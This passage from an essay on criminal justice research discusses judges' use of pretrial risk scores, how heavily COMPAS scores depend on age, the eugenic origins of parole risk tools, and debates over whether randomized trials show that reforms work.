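Other research also finds that Virginia judges use the tool unevenly. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan found wide variation in sentencing data and divided opinions in a survey of judges. Stevenson and Doleac quote one Virginia judge who explained a lack of interest in the scores by saying "I also don't go to psychics."

Results elsewhere have varied. New Jersey's jail population fell steeply after a bail reform that included risk assessment, while in Lucas County, Ohio, pretrial detention rose after the court adopted a tool, according to an opinion article in The Hill. Stevenson and Doleac suggested that judges' incentives might explain New Jersey's success. The state's governors appoint its judges, and recent governors had supported reform. Kentucky's judges face elections, and Virginia's need reappointment by the legislature, so they have more reason to fear looking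 soft on crime.

That is plausible, but evidence from two states isn't enough to establish it. Judges in both were under political pressure, and neither state penalized them for ignoring the tool, so comparing the two can't show the effect of either condition. New Jersey changed much else about bail at the same time. Kentucky and Virginia do show that a legislature can't count on a risk assessment to reduce incarceration if judges are free to disregard it, but not how a tool would perform with binding recommendations or with judges who wanted it to succeed.

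Researchers have since run a randomized controlled trial of a pretrial tool, similar to the experiment Doleac and Stevenson proposed in 2016. The tool's recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score made them less accurate. This goes against the hope that algorithms would do better without judges.

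## Writing on risk scores, their history and the limits of reform

### How much of a score is age

Judges who receive a COMPAS score can't see how it was calculated, because Equivant, the company behind the tool, keeps the formula secret. Equivant has named the inputs to its score for violent reoffending, which include age, age at first adjudication and history of violence. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) worked backwards from the scores to estimate how much they depended on age.

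Stevenson and Slobogin used 4,020 cases from 2013 and 2014 in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica had obtained the scores through a public records request for its study of racial bias. The data also covered each defendant's age, race, gender, current charge, juvenile record, and earlier arrests and imprisonment. Stevenson and Slobogin tested how well these facts predicted the score, not how well they predicted crime.

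Age alone explained 57% of the variation in defendants' scores, meaning that guessing the average score for a defendant's age, instead of the overall average, reduced the squared error by 57%. Current charge and criminal record together explained only about 20%, and race and gender together explained 10%. Because age is related to the other factors, Stevenson and Slobogin also measured what it added to a model that already included them. It added 48 percentage points, and no other factor added more than five. Age mattered less in Equivant's separate score for reoffending of any kind, explaining 27% of the variation on its own.

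The 57% is the share of the variation in scores that age explains, not the weight the formula gives to age. The data lacked some inputs that probably vary with age, such as employment, so the 57% may include some of their effect. Stevenson and Slobogin thought this made little practical difference, because young people get much higher scores either way. It would matter if someone tried to solve the problem by deleting age from the formula, because the related inputs would remain. The share also depends on the sample, and age would explain much less of the variation among defendants who were all in their twenties.

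They also reported that 18-year-olds scored twice as high as 40-year-olds on average, but that ratio means little. Some raw scores are negative, so Stevenson and Slobogin added five to each to make them all positive. Adding ten would have produced a smaller ratio. The percentages above don't depend on the number added.

Many tools with public formulas also give age a lot of weight, as Stevenson and Slobogin showed by comparing the points for youth with the points for a criminal record.

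| Tool | Extra points for being 18 instead of 50 | Points for a criminal record |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia sentencing, fraud and larceny | 21 | 15 for three or more adult felony convictions |
| Virginia sentencing, drugs | 8 | 5 for three adult felony convictions |
| Federal pretrial tool | 2 | 2 for five or more felony convictions |
| Public Safety Assessment, used for bail | 2 | 2 for three or more violent convictions |

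Some tools leave age out, including those that Ohio and Indiana use for people under supervision in the community.

### Risk and blame

The Supreme Court barred the death penalty for juvenile offenders in 2005 and mandatory life without parole for them in 2012, partly because it considered them less culpable than adults. Many states extend similar reasoning to young adults. A judge can therefore believe that a 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend but deserves less punishment, and weigh one against the other.

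Stevenson and Slobogin worried that a risk score upsets this balance. They gave the example of two defendants, James and Carl. James is 18 and charged with possessing marijuana. He has a similar charge pending and has missed court once. Carl is 40 and charged with aggravated assault. He has been to prison and has past convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine. The two could easily get the same COMPAS violence score, Carl because of his record and James mostly because of his age. If the judge takes "high risk" as a sign of bad character, James's youth will make him seem more blameworthy, though nobody thinks it should.

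Their evidence that judges make this mistake is indirect. They cited court opinions that treat dangerousness and bad character as nearly the same, and a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges said they were very familiar with their risk tool. But Virginia judges were lenient with young defendants, which suggests that at least some of them made allowances for youth. A better test would give judges the same case with and without an explanation of the score.

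The argument for keeping age in a risk score is that it predicts crime. The Prison Policy Initiative pointed out in *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) that violent crime peaks at around age 21, and James may be as likely as Carl to commit a violent offense. A score that ignored age would tend to understate the risk from young defendants and overstate it for older people with long records. Stevenson and Slobogin acknowledged that if prison is meant to keep likely offenders off the streets, one could argue for holding people through their peak years. Their objection is also weaker at bail hearings than at sentencing. But risk falls as people age, so a high risk at 19 is a poor reason for a sentence that runs until 40.

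Stevenson and Slobogin proposed that each score come with the three factors that contributed most to it, rather than asking courts to drop age or replace their tools. James's judge would see his age, the pending charge and the missed court date, while Carl's would see his current charge, his violent record and his time in prison. This would cost little, and a company could do it without publishing its whole formula. They thought the same problem arises with mental illness, and perhaps with addiction and poverty, which can also raise a score while making a person seem less to blame. *Young and Dangerous*, a later article on youth in risk tools, found that only their article had addressed this problem directly.

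### The eugenic origins of risk scores

The idea that a risk score reveals a person's type is as old as the scores themselves. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) traces the tools to the 1920s, when researchers proposed them for parole decisions. Many sentences were then indeterminate, so a parole board largely decided how long a person stayed in prison. The decision depended less on the offense than on the board's view of the prisoner. Those it considered "normals," capable of reform, might leave quickly, while those it thought innately defective could serve the legal maximum, sometimes decades for a minor crime.

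This practice drew on eugenic criminology, the theory that most crime comes from a class of people with inborn defects. Its supporters also favored long confinement because it stopped those people from having children. Stevenson and Cox argued that statistical scores became popular as a way to rank prisoners on a scale from normal to incorrigible.

The link is clearest for Eleanor and Sheldon Glueck, a married couple who ran a research group at Harvard. They believed that some people were born with criminal tendencies, visible in their personality and physique. They wanted special tribunals, free from the constraints of a criminal trial, to lock such people up for life. But they also thought that the state could steer these people away from crime if it found them early enough.

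Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, developed the first risk assessment tool that a parole system adopted. Illinois used it for decades. Chicago's sociologists were known for explaining crime by social conditions, which seems to contradict eugenics. Stevenson and Cox argued that these sociologists combined the two, and that Burgess's tool contained the concepts and vocabulary of eugenic criminology.

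Stevenson and Cox acknowledged that early writers on risk scores mostly didn't say they wanted to separate born criminals from everyone else. They relied instead on the writers' language and wider beliefs, and on the purpose the tools served. This is good evidence that eugenic ideas shaped how people understood the scores, but weaker evidence that the scores would not have existed without eugenics, since a parole board choosing whom to release would have wanted predictions whatever it believed about heredity.

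Stevenson and Cox wrote that people should not automatically condemn the tools for their unsavory origins. They added that scores aren't necessarily worse than judges' intuitions, and that officials could use them to offer people help. They are concerned about how people interpret "high risk." A 45% chance of arrest within a year might reflect a person's character or situation. In their example, a starving person left alone with somebody else's sandwich is at high risk of stealing it, but the obvious response is to provide food.

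The COMPAS results support this point. A score that varies mostly with age can't mainly be measuring a fixed type of person, because everyone's age changes.

### Fifty years of randomized trials

The early criminologists whom Stevenson and Cox described were extremely optimistic about engineering a better society. Stevenson had already criticized a much milder modern form of that optimism, the belief that researchers can find out by experiment which programs work and that governments can then expand them with predictable results. She called this the "engineer's view," and one of her examples was the mission statement of Arnold Ventures, her own funder.

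Stevenson (2023), in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World*, argued that most criminal justice reforms tested in randomized controlled trials have little lasting effect, and that the few that succeed usually fail when tried elsewhere. She began with criminologists David Farrington and Brandon Welsh's 2006 survey of 122 trials, which tested programs ranging from therapy and job training to boot camps. Only 29 trials (24%) found a statistically significant improvement, although the estimated effect was favorable in 77.

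This count is weaker evidence against the programs than it looks, and it can't show how many of them work. If none worked, chance alone should have produced about three significant improvements. Small trials also miss real effects. Stevenson replied that even trials with a 40% chance of detecting a worthwhile effect should have found one 40% of the time, but that assumes every program works. With trials that weak, a 24% success rate is roughly what one would expect if a little over half of the programs worked. However, researchers often don't publish failures, so the true success rate was probably below 24%.

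The repeated trials are stronger evidence. In Minneapolis, police officers responding to domestic violence calls were randomly assigned either to arrest the suspect or to give advice and separate the couple. Arrest led to substantially fewer repeat incidents over six months, and supporters of mandatory arrest laws across the country cited the result. The National Institute of Justice then funded six more trials, and only one found a significant benefit.

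Hawaii's Project HOPE punished every probation violation quickly but mildly, for example with a day in jail. A trial found that it greatly reduced drug use and time behind bars, and at least 160 places adopted the approach. Trials at five other sites detected no improvement. In a later trial with the original Hawaii judge, participants failed fewer drug tests but spent the same number of days in jail.

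A Chicago program that taught teenagers to think before reacting reportedly cut arrests for violent crime by 45–50%, but its effects on later groups were close to zero. A leading economics journal published the first result, while the later one appeared in the back pages of an unpublished paper on a different topic.

Stevenson also listed exceptions. Extra policing in high-crime spots slightly reduces crime there. Summer jobs for teenagers have reduced their involvement with the criminal justice system in several cities, but have not raised their average earnings later.

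She used the term "stabilizers" for forces that push people back toward the path they were already on. Someone who finishes a job program, for instance, still faces whatever made it hard to find work before. "Cascades" are the chain reactions reformers hope for, in which a job leads to housing, housing leads to security, and so on. She thinks cascades are rare. Successes may also depend on skilled staff, a charismatic judge or low local unemployment, which other places can't easily copy. She suggested that people have already removed the easy barriers and that the difficult ones remain.

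Stevenson presented these terms as a more abstract way to state the findings, and the trials don't test whether the terms explain those findings. A program that succeeds once and then fails elsewhere may have depended on local conditions, or its first result may have been luck.

Her claim covers limited programs that researchers can isolate and test, including through natural experiments. It excludes medicine and obvious direct benefits, such as feeding hungry people. Her own bail research does not quite fit this claim, since detention increased guilty pleas in Philadelphia and Harris County. She could reasonably answer that pleading guilty to get out of jail is a direct effect of detention.

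Stevenson saw three choices for people who still want to change things. They can give people what they need right away, accept small reforms with uncertain benefits, or attempt systemic reform, which she described as "flying half-blind."

### The replies

The journal Vital City and Hypertext, a journal of the Niskanen Center think tank, asked more than a dozen scholars, philanthropists, journalists and policymakers to respond. Vital City's *Editors’ Note* reported no broad consensus on how to read the evidence. In Vital City's *The Hubris of Social Scientists*, one contributor agreed with her core claim and with her view that trials in other social sciences are similarly disappointing. Marc Levin of the Council on Criminal Justice disagreed in Vital City's *The Case for Optimism*, arguing that randomized trials have made a big difference and that she had mostly missed the larger picture by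 focusing on details.

The most important disagreement is about evidence from outside randomized trials. Anna Harvey pointed to natural experiments showing benefits from community crime monitoring and from preventing home foreclosures. Alex Tabarrok argued that similar research strongly supports policing and incapacitation. Incapacitation is arguably outside Stevenson's claim because it affects crime directly, but the other examples are within it.

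Stevenson had partly anticipated this objection. A randomized trial is expensive and prestigious, so researchers usually finish and publish it whatever it finds. They can more easily abandon a natural experiment with a null result, and the many choices in analyzing one make it easier to search for a significant result. She cited an estimate that journals are over 30 times more likely to publish significant results than insignificant ones. This argument is a good reason to discount a collection of published successes, but it doesn't refute any particular study. The argument also applies to much of the research that made Stevenson's reputation.

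Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig objected to what they called the "YOLO approach to policy," meaning large changes without evidence in a world full of unintended consequences. Their objection exposes a gap in her argument, because the failure of small reforms doesn't show that big ones would succeed, and a big reform that goes wrong can do far more damage. Stevenson conceded that nobody can test systemic reform in advance. She claimed only that people who want large changes will have to look beyond what trials can evaluate.

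Aaron Chalfin and Sherry Glied defended small improvements, arguing that they can add up. Stevenson answered that a trial too small to detect a modest gain also can't rule out a modest loss, so a series of small steps might lead in the wrong direction. Her objection applies when the effects are unknown, but it has less force for something like text-message reminders, which are cheap and have measurably reduced missed court dates.

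Some respondents accepted her criticism of researchers but wanted better research rather than less of it. In Vital City's *Causal Research*, a contributor argued that journals should publish null results and that researchers should test programs repeatedly before they expand. Stevenson also hopes that researchers' incentives will change.

### A more hopeful account

Doleac, Stevenson's co-author on the Virginia study, takes a more optimistic view in *The Science of Second Chances* (2026). Slobogin (2026) praised the book in *What Really Works?*, a review published that November. The book reports that collecting DNA from people who are arrested deters crime, that electronic monitoring reduces future incarceration compared with prison, and that people whose charges are dismissed, especially first-time defendants, are less likely to return to court.

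The book also reports many failures. Rules that stop employers from asking about criminal records reduce job offers, because employers guess instead. Programs that combine job assistance with other services after release have disappointing results and sometimes increase crime. Doleac and Stevenson agree that short-term transitional jobs don't lead to lasting employment.

Slobogin described the studies in the book as randomized controlled trials, but many are natural experiments that use abrupt policy changes, eligibility cutoffs or differences between neighboring jurisdictions. Doleac herself distinguishes the two in Davis Vanguard's *Jennifer Doleac Says Criminal Justice Reform Must Follow Evidence, Not Assumptions* (2026). Stevenson trusts randomized trials partly because they have less publication bias, so a reader who shares her concern will be more cautious about the book's successes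 than Slobogin was.

Doleac and Stevenson cite conflicting evidence on some questions. Doleac reports that cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and change habits of thought, can reduce reoffending both in prison and among people at high risk of going there. Stevenson cited a review in which large trials of psychological programs in prison found no significant effect, as well as the Chicago results, which faded over time. The therapy may work only under some conditions, which would be consistent with both accounts but of limited help to an official deciding whether to pay for it.

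Doleac also argues that the certainty of consequences deters crime better than their severity. Project HOPE applied a version of that idea to people on probation, but its early success did not last. A DNA database instead makes the police more likely to identify whoever committed a crime. Deterrence may therefore depend more on whether offenders expect to be caught than on how strictly a court enforces probation rules, though neither economist's evidence tests this directly.
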